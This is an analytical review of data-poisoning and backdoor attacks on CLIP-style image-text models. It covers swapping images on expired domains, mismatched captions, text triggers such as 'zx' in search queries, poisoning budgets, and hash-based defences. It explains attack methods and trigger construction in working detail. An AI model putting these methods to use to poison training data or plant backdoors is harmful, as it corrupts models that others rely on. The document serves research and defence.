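Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison a dataset in practice by replacing images and keeping their existing captions. They downloaded LAION-400M and replaced only images hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought. They changed only their own copy, so nobody else received the altered files.

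The first goal was misclassification. The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes, each named in at least 1,000 captions on cheap, purchasable domains. For the class "apple", for example, they took 1,000 captions containing the word and put one unrelated picture under all of them. They did the same for the other nine classes with other pictures. The domains for all ten attacks would have cost at most $1,000 in total. Each attack used 1,000 images, which is

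$$\frac{1{,}000}{408{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00025\%$$

of the dataset. (The paper's appendix gives 0.000025%, which is ten times too low.)

The second goal was to get harmless pictures blocked by a safety filter built on the poisoned model. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a filter that embeds a picture with CLIP and blocks it if the embedding is too close to that of any concept on a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe.

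They trained one CLIP model from scratch on the dataset with all these changes, making 32 passes through the data on 16 GPUs. Zero-shot classification gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. The filter attack worked for 90% of its ten targets, or nine, according to the appendix, and for "above 90%" according to the main text.

The filter was probably easier to fool because it blocks a picture that is close enough to any concept on its list, whereas a picture is misclassified only if it is closer to the target class than to each of the 999 others. The ten filter attacks may also have strengthened one another's effect, because they all used the same kind of caption. Together they added up to 10,000 pairs of harmless pictures and unsafe text to the training set, and a single attack with 1,000 pairs might work less well.

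The experiment shows that someone who can change only image files can make a CLIP model misclassify a chosen picture, even when the training set has over 400 million pairs. The success rates are less certain. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). That calculation treats the ten attacks as independent, although they shared one model. A second training run might have given a different result. Carlini and Terzis could train 32 models because their datasets were far smaller.

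The ten classes were also favourable to the attack, because the researchers required each to have 1,000 usable captions. They don't report how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have qualified. A word that occurs in one caption in 100,000 would appear only about 29 times across all the expired domains in LAION-400M, and the experiment doesn't show whether 29 swapped pictures would be enough. The researchers also didn't try a backdoor, which would have required serving many different pictures with the same trigger.

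A more careful victim might also have noticed the attack, because each target picture appeared 1,000 times. A search for exact duplicates would find the copies unless the attacker altered each one slightly.

### Has anyone done this?

Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had already exploited this weakness, since it had existed for years. They looked for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images.

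For Conceptual Captions, the researchers had the original image files to compare with. Among domains hosting more than ten of the images, they found one that a speculator had bought and that answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone downloading the dataset would have received that advertisement paired with unrelated captions, which amounts to accidental poisoning.

LAION-400M was harder to search because the original files no longer existed. The researchers instead compared CLIP embeddings from the dataset's release with those from their own downloads in April and August 2022. They counted an image as modified if its embedding's similarity to the original was below 0.99. By this measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, over 40% of the dataset. Since the number barely rose between the two downloads, part of it may come from differences in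 image processing. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and none looked malicious.

They concluded that they had no evidence of a real attack. The search was reasonable for finding large takeovers, but it could have missed a small attack. Three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions were enough for an attack on a picture to succeed about 40% of the time, and the search of that dataset skipped domains with ten images or fewer. In LAION-400M, an attacker could spread 1,000 pictures over many small domains. The search inspected only thousands of the 5.6 million domains, so it would have covered few of the attacker's.

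### Comparing each file with a fingerprint

The standard defence is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file, even to a single bit, gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The publisher computes the hash $H(x)$ of each picture $x$ at the time of collection and adds it to the list. Someone who later downloads a file $x'$ from that address keeps it only if

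$$H(x')=H(x).$$

A swapped picture fails the hash check, whatever it shows. The publisher has to compute the hash before any swap, because a hash computed afterwards would match the attacker's picture.

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets had such hashes, both old face datasets. Almost nobody used the hashes, and only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B-en, also had hashes, but they covered only the text of the URL and caption, so they did not protect against a replaced image.

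Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new security flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks. They added that three more datasets without hashes had appeared after they first published their findings.

There is a reason to leave the check out. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these harmless changes alters the hash. The researchers compared the files of Conceptual Captions from 2018 with a new download in 2023:

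| Images in Conceptual Captions | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and identical to the original | 1.1 million |

A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still available. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 images in this dataset, so the check would have removed nearly 700 images for each one the attacker could have replaced. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy could reasonably accept the risk of skipping the check.

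Checking images against a *perceptual hash* discards fewer of them, because the hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but a determined attacker can still adjust a false picture until its hash matches that of the original.

### Which datasets and downloaders use hashes now?

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the publishers of Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes of the image files. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links in it to images of child abuse. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the new list, like the old one, contains addresses instead of images, along with a hash of each image file.

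Many people who download these lists still get no protection unless they turn it on. Most of the requests that the researchers logged in 2022 and 2023 came from one program, img2dataset, for which they wrote an option that checks SHA-256 hashes. According to the documentation on PyPI's *img2dataset* page for version 1.47.0, the program computes and saves a hash of every file it downloads, but doesn't compare it with the publisher's hash by default. The documentation recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also reject some good pictures that websites have slightly changed. A user who keeps the default settings therefore trains on whatever the address serves, though the saved hashes would let someone look for swapped pictures later.

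People do still download lists of this kind from scratch. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 99.6 million of the 128 million samples in one of them, DataComp-Medium, were downloadable. In OBELICS, which consists of whole web documents with text and images, only half the documents were still complete in June 2024. (Not everyone keeps the original captions. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had a model write new ones for about 325 million DataComp images, and a swapped picture would then receive a caption of its own.)

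An attacker could not necessarily take over every image that fails to download, because a website may have deleted the image or blocked automatic downloads while its owner still holds the domain. In Conceptual Captions, about 12% of the images were missing by 2023, but the 2022 survey found only 1% on expired domains. The survey is still the better guide to how many images an attacker could control, though it is four years old and domains have expired and changed hands since.

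Some newer download tools check files for a different purpose. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that its publishers also distribute as a list of web addresses. The program accepts a file only after it has downloaded completely, which keeps out broken images and error pages served as images. It would accept an attacker's picture because it is a valid image file.

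Another way to avoid the problem is to train on an old copy of the images. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used copies of Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M that someone had downloaded in 2021. The aim was to avoid dead links, but a stored copy is also safe from anyone who bought a domain after that year. The Conceptual Captions copy has 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images. Downloading the dataset in 2023 and checking hashes would have left only 1.1 million.

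Few publishers can legally distribute such copies of ordinary web pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids this problem by including only images believed to be in the public domain, which its maintainers store themselves. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes the same solution for pictures under Creative Commons licences, and lists poisoning among the dangers of LAION's dead links. A stored copy is unaffected by later changes to the original file, but if an attacker replaced the file before it was copied, the dataset keeps the attacker's version.

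## Can the text side be the target, or carry the trigger?

The attacks on CLIP described so far make the model misclassify a picture. An image search engine starts from text instead. The user types a sentence, the text encoder embeds it, and the engine returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of the sentence. This makes the attacker's job easier, because an error in either encoder can bring up the wrong pictures.

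Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to make sure that the poisoning changed the image encoder. They say in a footnote that an attacker who needs an error in only one of the two encoders, no matter which, doesn't face this difficulty. They also attacked the text encoder but give no details or success rate. A year later, Yang and colleagues described such an attack in detail and tested it on image search.

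### Sending a search to the wrong pictures

The attacker in their study can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. They test three attacks. Here $T_A$ is a set of captions about class $A$, such as sheep, and $X_B$ is a set of pictures of class $B$, such as aeroplanes.

- Attack I pairs the sheep captions with a single aeroplane picture $x^*$, giving the poisoned set $\{(t,x^*):t\in T_A\}$. It succeeds if new sentences about sheep bring up that picture.
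- Attack II pairs the sheep captions with various aeroplane pictures, giving pairs $(t,x)$ with $t\in T_A$ and $x\in X_B$. It succeeds if new sentences about sheep bring up aeroplane pictures that were not in the training set.
- Attack III carries out Attack II for two pairs of classes at once.

None of these needs a special trigger word. Any ordinary sentence about sheep should set off the attack, even one that says "lamb" instead, so the attack affects users who search for sheep in the normal way.

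Yang and colleagues measure success with two numbers. For each query $t$ in a test set $Q$, let $r(t)$ be the position of the highest-ranked target picture in the search results. Then

$$\text{Hit@}K=\frac{\#\{t\in Q:\ r(t)\le K\}}{|Q|},\qquad \text{MinRank}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t\in Q}r(t).$$

Hit@K is the share of queries that return at least one target picture among the first K results, and MinRank is the average position of the best-placed target. The attacker wants a high Hit@K and a low MinRank, but the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose the targets are aeroplanes, and four queries return their first aeroplane at positions 1, 1, 2 and 20 under one model and at 2, 2, 3 and 3 under another. The first model has the better Hit@1 (50% against 0%), but the second has the better MinRank (2.5 against 6).

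The experiments fine-tune OpenAI's published CLIP model for ten passes on one of two datasets. The first, Flickr-PASCAL, has about 161,000 pairs. Most come from Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs without class labels, and the rest are half of PASCAL, which has 50 photographs in each of 20 classes and five captions per photograph. The other half of PASCAL is the test set, with 500 pictures and 125 captions about sheep. The second dataset, COCO, is about four times as large, with a test set of 3,900 pictures. In Attacks I and II, the attacker adds 125 poisoned pairs to Flickr-PASCAL (0.08%) and 1,420 to COCO (0.24%).

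| Attack | Dataset | Query and target | Hit@10 without attack | Hit@10 with attack | MinRank without attack | MinRank with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, one aeroplane | 3.2% | 96.8% | 79.2 | 2.2 |
| I | COCO | Boat, one dog | 3.6% | 78.4% | 153.9 | 12.7 |
| II | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, aeroplanes | 20.0% | 93.6% | 51.0 | 2.2 |
| II | COCO | Boat, dogs | 11.6% | 51.6% | 123.1 | 15.3 |
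| III | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, aeroplanes | 21.6% | 97.6% | 46.6 | 2.2 |
| III | Flickr-PASCAL | Sofa, birds | 20.8% | 55.2% | 33.9 | 12.8 |
| III | COCO | Boat, dogs | 12.0% | 60.4% | 125.4 | 13.9 |
| III | COCO | Zebra, trains | 3.2% | 51.6% | 288.5 | 12.8 |

In Attack II on Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@5 rose from 8.8% to 86.4%. The 8.8% figure isn't quite the right comparison, because it comes from randomly chosen test sentences, a few of which may be about aeroplanes. With sheep sentences, the published CLIP model had a Hit@5 of 0.8%, or one query in 125, before any fine-tuning, so the attack's true effect is slightly larger than the increase in the table.

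The attack on COCO was weaker, even though it used a higher poisoning rate. A dog came first for only 1.2% of the boat queries. Part of the gap comes from the larger test set, which makes high positions harder to reach. In a random ordering, the highest-ranked of 25 aeroplanes among 500 pictures would average about position 19, and the highest-ranked of 50 dogs among 3,900 about position 76. The ranks under attack were 2.2 and 15.3, which are better than random by factors of roughly nine and five, so the difference between the two attacks is smaller than the raw ranks imply.

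The rate of 0.08% also makes the attack on Flickr-PASCAL look subtler than it is. PASCAL's training half has 25 sheep photographs with five captions each, or 125 correct pairs, and the attacker adds 125 false ones. Flickr30k may contain a few more sheep, but the model still trains on roughly one false sheep pair for every true one. The attack still worked with less poison, and at 0.03% (about 50 pairs) MinRank was already down to 6.

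When Yang and colleagues tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes, MinRank averaged around 10 in most cases. The hardest target was "person". They found that many pictures labelled as other classes, such as chairs and television monitors, also show people, so the training set has far more correct pairs about people than the labels indicate. Correct pairs seem to weaken a poisoned pair mainly when they are about the same subject.

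The attacker doesn't need to know which pictures the search engine will hold. In a further test, the poisoned pairs went into Visual Genome, another captioned collection, and the sheep queries still put an aeroplane from PASCAL among the first five results 88% of the time. Ordinary searches hardly suffered from the attacks. On Flickr-PASCAL, the right picture was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time after Attack II, compared with 97.1% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. (Yang and colleagues could also undo the attack by fine-tuning the model further on clean data.)

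### Which encoder is more vulnerable?

To find out which encoder contributes more to the attack, Yang and colleagues repeated Attack II with one encoder frozen. Freezing the text encoder means only the image embeddings can change, and vice versa. They later ran the test five more times on Flickr-PASCAL, and the last two columns give the averages of those runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

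| Encoder trained | Hit@1, main run | MinRank, main run | Hit@1, five runs | MinRank, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.0% | 2.19 | 20.8% (6.5) | 2.44 (0.44) |
| Image only | 20.0% | 3.02 | 13.0% (0.7) | 2.82 (0.22) |
| Text only | 25.6% | 3.47 | 25.1% (4.1) | 3.78 (0.18) |
| Neither | 0% | 47.9 | 0% | 83.6 (20.2) |

Training only the image encoder gave the better MinRank, and training only the text encoder gave the better Hit@1. As in the example with four queries, a poisoned text encoder puts an aeroplane first more often, but for more queries the first aeroplane is far down the list.

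In the main run, the gap in Hit@1, 32 queries against 25 out of 125, is too small to trust on its own. The repeated runs are stronger evidence, because text-only training had nearly twice the Hit@1 of image-only training and the gap in MinRank was several times the standard deviation. The row where neither encoder changes also varies a lot, so the repeats probably used different halves of PASCAL for testing, which makes their agreement more convincing.

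But this evidence covers only one pair of classes on one small dataset. On COCO, in a single run, text-only training scored higher on Hit@1, Hit@5 and Hit@10, and image-only training scored higher only from Hit@20 onwards. On Flickr-PASCAL, image-only training was already ahead at Hit@5. Which encoder is more vulnerable therefore depends on how many results the user looks at and how many pictures the engine holds.

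Yang and colleagues also compared the embeddings from poisoned and clean models to see which encoder had changed more. The results conflict. The main text says that image embeddings changed more on both datasets, but in the appendix, text embeddings changed significantly more across five runs on Flickr-PASCAL, with an average cosine distance of 0.103 against 0.094 for images. With only one caption per image, image embeddings changed more (0.047 against 0.044). Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret, because the two encoders spread their embeddings differently, so a shift of the same size may matter more in one than in the other.

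The setting also limits the conclusion, because freezing an encoder makes sense only when it is already good, and both encoders here had learned from 400 million pairs. A model trained from scratch has no good encoder to freeze, so fitting a false pair may change its two encoders in quite different proportions. Yang and colleagues say only that poisoning affects the encoders in different ways. Their data support that for this kind of fine-tuning, but I would not extend it to a general ranking of images and text.

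The firmer finding is that poisoning either encoder alone is enough for the attack to work. With the image encoder frozen, Hit@5 still averaged 75% over the five runs, compared with less than 1% for the untouched model, so poisoned pairs can corrupt the text encoder by itself.

### Writing better false captions

Yang and colleagues reuse existing captions. Yao and colleagues, in their ToxicTextCLIP paper (NeurIPS 2025), argue that such captions often work poorly for this. One of their examples for the class "zebra" is "people watch the zebras from the deck of the tent". If an attacker pairs a picture with this sentence, the model learns to associate the picture with people and tents as well as zebras. Many classes also have too few captions. In a collection of a million, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30.

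ToxicTextCLIP deals with these problems in two stages, both of which use a published CLIP model that differs from the victim's. The first stage looks for captions whose background suits the target class. To separate the background from the class, it deletes words. For a caption with picture $x$, it generates every version $s$ that leaves out up to a set number of words, and scores each one by

$$\text{score}(s)=\cos\big(g(s),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(g(s),Z\big),$$

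where $g$ and $f$ are the text and image encoders and $Z$ is the average embedding of template sentences such as "a photo of a zebra". The version with the highest score describes the picture well without naming the class, so it serves as the background. ToxicTextCLIP then ranks the full captions by how close their backgrounds lie to $Z$.

This example applies the process to the zebra caption, using made-up similarities. The version "people watch from the deck of the tent" has a similarity of 0.24 to the picture and 0.12 to $Z$, so its score is the difference, 0.12. The version "people watch the zebras" has similarities of 0.27 and 0.25, so it scores only 0.02. The first version scores higher and is therefore the background. A caption whose background is about grassland would rank above this one, because its background's similarity to $Z$ would be higher, perhaps 0.20. The search is slow,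 since a ten-word caption has 385 versions with one to four words missing. Yao and colleagues found that allowing more deletions improved the attack but took more computation.

The second stage writes new captions. It takes the embedding of a selected caption, adds 0.3 times the embedding of the caption's picture, and passes the result to a small text generator trained to turn embeddings back into sentences. The generator also receives the picture itself. It produces several candidates, and a filter picks them one at a time, always choosing the one least similar to those already picked. The filter uses *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "A zebra on grass" and "a zebra in water" share two of six words, so their similarity is 0.33. The new captions join the pool, and the two stages can run again. For "zebra", one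 resulting caption mentions stripes, grasslands and wildlife photography, but not a tent.

Yao and colleagues tested these captions on CLIP models trained from scratch on a million pairs from either Conceptual Captions or YFCC. They chose 24 pictures, gave each a random wrong class, and paired each with 35 poisoned captions. The 35 pairs for each picture make up 0.0035% of the training set, and all 24 pictures together use 840 pairs.

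| Source of the false captions | Conceptual Captions | YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Existing captions, following Yang and colleagues | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 22 of 24 (91.7%) |

The improvement of eight pictures on Conceptual Captions is probably real, but the tests of individual components show smaller differences. Removing either the selection stage or the writing stage left the attack succeeding on 20 or 21 of the 24 pictures, so it is hard to tell how much each stage contributes. The variety of the captions seems to matter more. With an ordinary text generator and no filter for shared words, 18 attacks succeeded, and adding only the filter raised this to 22. This agrees with Carlini and Terzis's argument that varied captions make the model move the picture instead of the text.

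The target here is still a single picture, even though the attack works through text. The victim models were also weak, with clean zero-shot accuracy of 33% with Conceptual Captions and 11% with YFCC. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs might be less affected by the same number of poisoned captions.

Better captions also helped an attack that uses a visual trigger. When Yao and colleagues combined Carlini and Terzis's patch with their own captions, Hit@1 rose from 79.3% to 85.7%.

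### A trigger in the search query

ToxicTextCLIP's other attacks put the trigger in the text. The attacker takes pictures of boats and gives them captions about other things, each with the same extra word or sentence at the end. A picture of a boat might have the caption "a dog asleep on a sofa zx". The pairs have only the boats and the trigger in common, so the model can fit them all by learning to place any sentence with the trigger near pictures of boats. This is Carlini and Terzis's backdoor with the roles of image and text swapped.

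| | Trigger in the picture | Trigger in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures | Varied subjects, all with a patch | Boats |
| Poisoned captions | Basketball | Varied subjects, all ending in "zx" |
| What sets off the backdoor | A picture with the patch | A query with the word |
| Result | The picture counts as a basketball | The search returns boats |

The word trigger was "zx", which rarely appears in ordinary captions. Yao and colleagues put it in 100 poisoned pairs (0.01% of the training set), made from 20 boat pictures with five captions each. For the sentence trigger, "Please return high-quality results.", they used 50 boat pictures. They tested the backdoors by adding the triggers to COCO captions and counting how often boats ranked first. The simple version below attaches the trigger to randomly chosen captions.

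| Trigger | Training data | Hit@1, simple version | Hit@1, ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Conceptual Captions | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Sentence | Conceptual Captions | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Word | YFCC | 50.5% | 70.6% |
| Sentence | YFCC | 67.0% | 79.1% |

Hit@1 was 0.4% without an attack, and even random captions raised it to between 50% and 72%, so most of the effect comes from the trigger itself. In one case, the extra steps made the attack weaker than using random captions, with Hit@1 on Conceptual Captions at 65% when the attacker generated new captions for the word trigger without first selecting suitable ones. All the backdoors targeted boats, so the experiments don't show how much the results depend on the target class. Three defences generally weakened the attacks but did not stop them.

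Yao and colleagues built the simple version themselves because they found no earlier text-based backdoor for CLIP. *BadCM* (2024) had already described backdoors for image-text search, with separate methods for poisoning images and text, but its training examples all have class labels as well. ToxicTextCLIP is new in that it attacks CLIP's training on unlabelled web pairs. Text triggers are still unusual, and *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (August 2026) assumes a visual trigger when it describes a backdoor attack on CLIP.

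One reason may be that it's less obvious who would use a text trigger. An attacker can put a patch on a picture and upload it to a service that classifies images. With a search engine, other people type the queries, and they wouldn't normally type "zx". The attacker would need to control software that adds words to the query, or choose a phrase that people already use. The sentence trigger is closer to such a phrase, because a user might ask for high-quality results. Yang and colleagues' attack avoids the problem because it needs no trigger, but it affects only searches for the chosen subject.

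### When both sides carry a trigger

Yao and colleagues did not test a backdoor with triggers in both the picture and the text, which they consider impractical because the attacker would have to supply both at once. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, tried the combination on a different kind of model, InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction. They trained it to produce a fixed target image when the triggers were present, and measured how much each trigger contributed.

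Let $v$ be a score for how much closer the output is to the attacker's image than to the correct one. The contribution of the text trigger is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the image trigger is already there:

$$\phi_{\text{text}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{text})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{image})\big].$$

The image trigger's contribution has the same form. In one test, 5% of the training data had both a white box in the image and the word "mignneko" in the instruction. The text trigger contributed 0.953 and the image trigger 0.005. Across all 18 combinations of triggers and poisoning rates, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00 and the image trigger at most 0.14.

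The image trigger sometimes helped. When a pair of glasses and the word "anonymous" were planted together in 5% of the data, the glasses contributed 0.106. The published figures imply that the glasses alone raised the score by about 0.22 but added nothing once the word was present, because the text was already enough to trigger the attack.

This is only weak evidence that text is the weaker side in CLIP. An image editor has to follow its instruction closely, so the text may dominate for reasons unrelated to poisoning. CLIP embeds images and text separately, so a trigger in one cannot make the encoder for the other ignore its input.

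### Which side is easier to poison in practice?

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning images is generally more practical than poisoning text in web-scale datasets, citing the work of Carlini and colleagues on expired domains. But Yao and colleagues claim an advantage for text, because websites and training programs compress and crop pictures, which can damage a visual trigger, while text stays intact as it spreads from site to site.

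Huang and colleagues' claim is about getting poison into a dataset, while Yao and colleagues' claim is about whether the poison survives once it's there. The attacker's access depends on when they act.

Once a publisher has released a list of addresses and captions, only the pictures can still change. Huang and colleagues have this situation in mind, and they are right about it. But image-only poisoning has no such advantage before the list exists, because the seven image-text datasets in the original survey by Carlini and colleagues take their captions automatically from the code of web pages. Anyone who puts up a page can write the caption as easily as choose the picture, and Yao and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. The drawbacks are that the dataset's builders may never visit the page, and that a picture of a boat with a caption about a dog might not pass a filter like LAION's.

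In frontrunning attacks on Wikipedia, by contrast, an outsider can alter text more easily than images. But Wikipedia's snapshots are mostly used to train language models, so these attacks matter for CLIP only if a dataset takes its captions from the snapshots.

An attacker who can change only pictures could still carry out Yang and colleagues' Attack II by serving pictures of aeroplanes at listed addresses whose captions mention sheep. A text trigger is harder to plant this way, because the attacker can't add "zx" to a published caption. They would have to find a phrase that already occurs in enough captions on domains they can buy, and the correct pairs containing that phrase would weaken the attack. None of these studies has tried it.

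Yao and colleagues state that text is more durable than images but don't test it. Their experiments place the poisoned pairs directly in the training set, so neither the images nor the captions go through the web first. Cropping can cut a patch off an image, but captions can change too. The title of the Conceptual Captions paper describes the dataset's text as "cleaned, hypernymed", which means that specific terms were replaced with more general ones. A dataset's users may also have a model rewrite every caption, as Oh and colleagues did, and a meaningless string like "zx" would be unlikely to survive that. Even an unedited caption can lose its trigger, because the CLIP models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned read at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would miss a trigger at the end of a longer caption.

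## Do paired datasets need fewer poisoned examples?

Carlini and Terzis claim that attacking CLIP takes "orders of magnitude fewer injections" than earlier attacks. They say clean-label attacks had required poisoning about 1% of the training data on average, while attacks on CLIP require 0.01% for a backdoor and 0.0001% to target one picture. Later papers repeat the comparison. Huang and colleagues compare the 0.01% with 1% to 10% for supervised learning in general, without mentioning that the original comparison was with clean-label attacks.

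Carlini and Terzis cite two papers for the 1% figure, but neither shows that attacks on supervised learning need to poison that much of the data. The feature-collision study by Shafahi and colleagues poisoned 0.06% of the data in one test and 0.1% in another. The study by Saha, Tejankar and colleagues trained self-supervised encoders on unlabeled data. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues did poison 1% of CIFAR-10, but that rate was a fixed test condition and does not establish the minimum.

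The table lists the main poisoning budgets from the experiments described so far. For image-text pairs, it includes only models trained from scratch, because fine-tuning uses a much smaller dataset and puts the poisoned pairs at the end of training.

| Study | Goal | Poisoned examples | Training set | Rate | Success rate | Label or caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled images** | | | | | | |
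| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer only | One picture | 1 | 1,801 | 0.06% | 100% | Correct |
| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers | One picture | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | About 60% | Correct |
| Geiping and colleagues | One picture | About 640 | 1.28 million | 0.05% | 80% | Correct |
| Turner and colleagues | Trigger | 75 | 50,000 | 0.15% | Over 50% for half the classes | Correct |
| Chen and colleagues | One picture | 5 | About 600,000 | 0.0008% | 100% | False |
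| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | Trigger | 57 | About 600,000 | 0.01% | About 90% | False |
| Chen and colleagues, noise pattern | Trigger | 115 | About 600,000 | 0.02% | 97% | False |
| **Unlabelled images** | | | | | | |
| Carlini, CIFAR-10 budget | One picture | About 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 67% (average of three datasets) | None |
| Saha, Tejankar and colleagues | Trigger | About 650 | 127,000 | 0.5% | 9% to 29% (methods that match two views) | None |
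| **Image-text pairs** | | | | | | |
| Carlini and Terzis | One picture | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% | Mismatched |
| Carlini and Terzis | One picture | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% | Mismatched |
| Yao and colleagues | One picture | 35 | 1 million | 0.0035% | 96% | Mismatched |
| Carlini and colleagues | One picture | 1,000 | 408 million | 0.00025% | 60% | Mismatched |
| Carlini and Terzis | Trigger | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | About 50% | Mismatched |
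| Yao and colleagues | Trigger word in a search | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% | 93% | Mismatched |

The rates differ far more than the counts. Carlini and Terzis, for example, point out that attacking semi-supervised learning took a rate 1,000 times higher than attacking CLIP. That compares Carlini's 50 images in CIFAR-10 with three pairs in Conceptual Captions:

$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.0001\%}=\frac{50}{3}\times\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000}\approx 17\times 60\approx 1{,}000.$$

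The attacker used about 17 times fewer examples, and the remaining factor of 60 in the poisoning rate comes from the larger dataset. Dataset size explains even more of the difference for backdoors. Carlini and Terzis used 300 images, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500, so the rates differ a hundredfold but the counts differ less than twofold.

### Comparing false captions with false labels

All the image-text attacks in the table use mismatched pairs. They differ from clean-label attacks in two ways, because the model learns from captions instead of class labels and the attacker can describe the image falsely. A fairer comparison would also let the attacker put false labels on the supervised model's training images.

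An attacker who controls the labels can easily poison a supervised classifier by mislabeling the target picture. Carlini and Terzis describe CLIP as harder to attack in this way, because a false caption may change the text encoder instead of the image encoder.

The face recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues are the closest match. Their system chooses among 1,283 people, compared with 1,000 classes in Carlini and Terzis's zero-shot classification tests. Five falsely labelled images had a higher success rate than three mismatched pairs (100% against 40%), and for a backdoor, 57 images had a higher rate than 300 pairs (about 90% against 50%). Chen and colleagues also applied a stricter test, counting a prediction only if the system was more than 85% confident in it.

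The supervised system was therefore about as easy to fool as CLIP, or easier, when measured by the number of poisoned examples. The poisoning rates are harder to compare. Because some people had many more images than others, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person for each pass through the data, or 115,470 images per pass. The numbers of poisoned images they tested with the noise pattern (115, 230, 577 and 1,154) are almost exactly 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that total. Their rates are about five times those in the table if measured against one pass instead of the whole dataset. The rate for the sunglasses backdoor is then 0.05%, compared with 0.01% for CLIP. Aligned faces may also be an easy case, since the glasses always appear in about the same place on otherwise similar pictures.

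The opposite comparison would be a clean-label attack on CLIP. The banana variant in *CleanCLIP*, which keeps the true captions, used 1,500 images, or 0.05% of Conceptual Captions, the same rate as Geiping and colleagues' clean-label attack on ImageNet. But *CleanCLIP* also used 1,500 images for its mismatched attacks, so this number isn't the minimum for either kind of attack.

A direct test would train a classifier and a CLIP model on the same pictures with the same trigger, giving the poisoned pictures false labels for the classifier and false captions for CLIP. None of these studies did that. Their results suggest that much of CLIP's apparent weakness comes from a lack of human review, which lets mismatched pairs into the data. They give little reason to think that learning from text makes a model easier to poison.

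A labelled dataset should then have the same weakness if its labels come from the web unchecked, and reliably removing mismatched pairs would reduce the weakness in a captioned dataset.

### Does the count matter, or the rate?

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a dataset 100 times larger needs 100 times as much poison. If it needs a fixed number of examples, larger datasets are no harder to poison, and the percentages in the table are tiny because the datasets are large.

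Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects the attack by using smaller datasets, since training on larger ones would have cost too much. They fixed the number of poisoned pairs, each containing a patched picture, at 300 or 75. They then measured the backdoor z-score, which shows how strongly the patch makes the model represent different pictures as similar. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score hardly changed between 50,000 and three million training pairs. With 75, it stayed roughly steady up to one million training pairs and then fell.

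| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Rate | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | Strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | Strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | Strong |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | Weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | Weaker |

They conclude that once the attacker has added enough examples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. The results with 300 poisoned pairs fit this, since cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 60 had almost no effect. But a minimum rate would also explain the results. Every strong backdoor in the table has a rate of at least 0.0075%, and every weaker one has a rate below 0.004%. If the attack fails below roughly 0.005%, then 300 pairs should start to fail in a dataset of about six million, twice the size of the largest one tested. The experiment shows that adding more poison above some level doesn't help, but not whether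 that level is a count or a rate.

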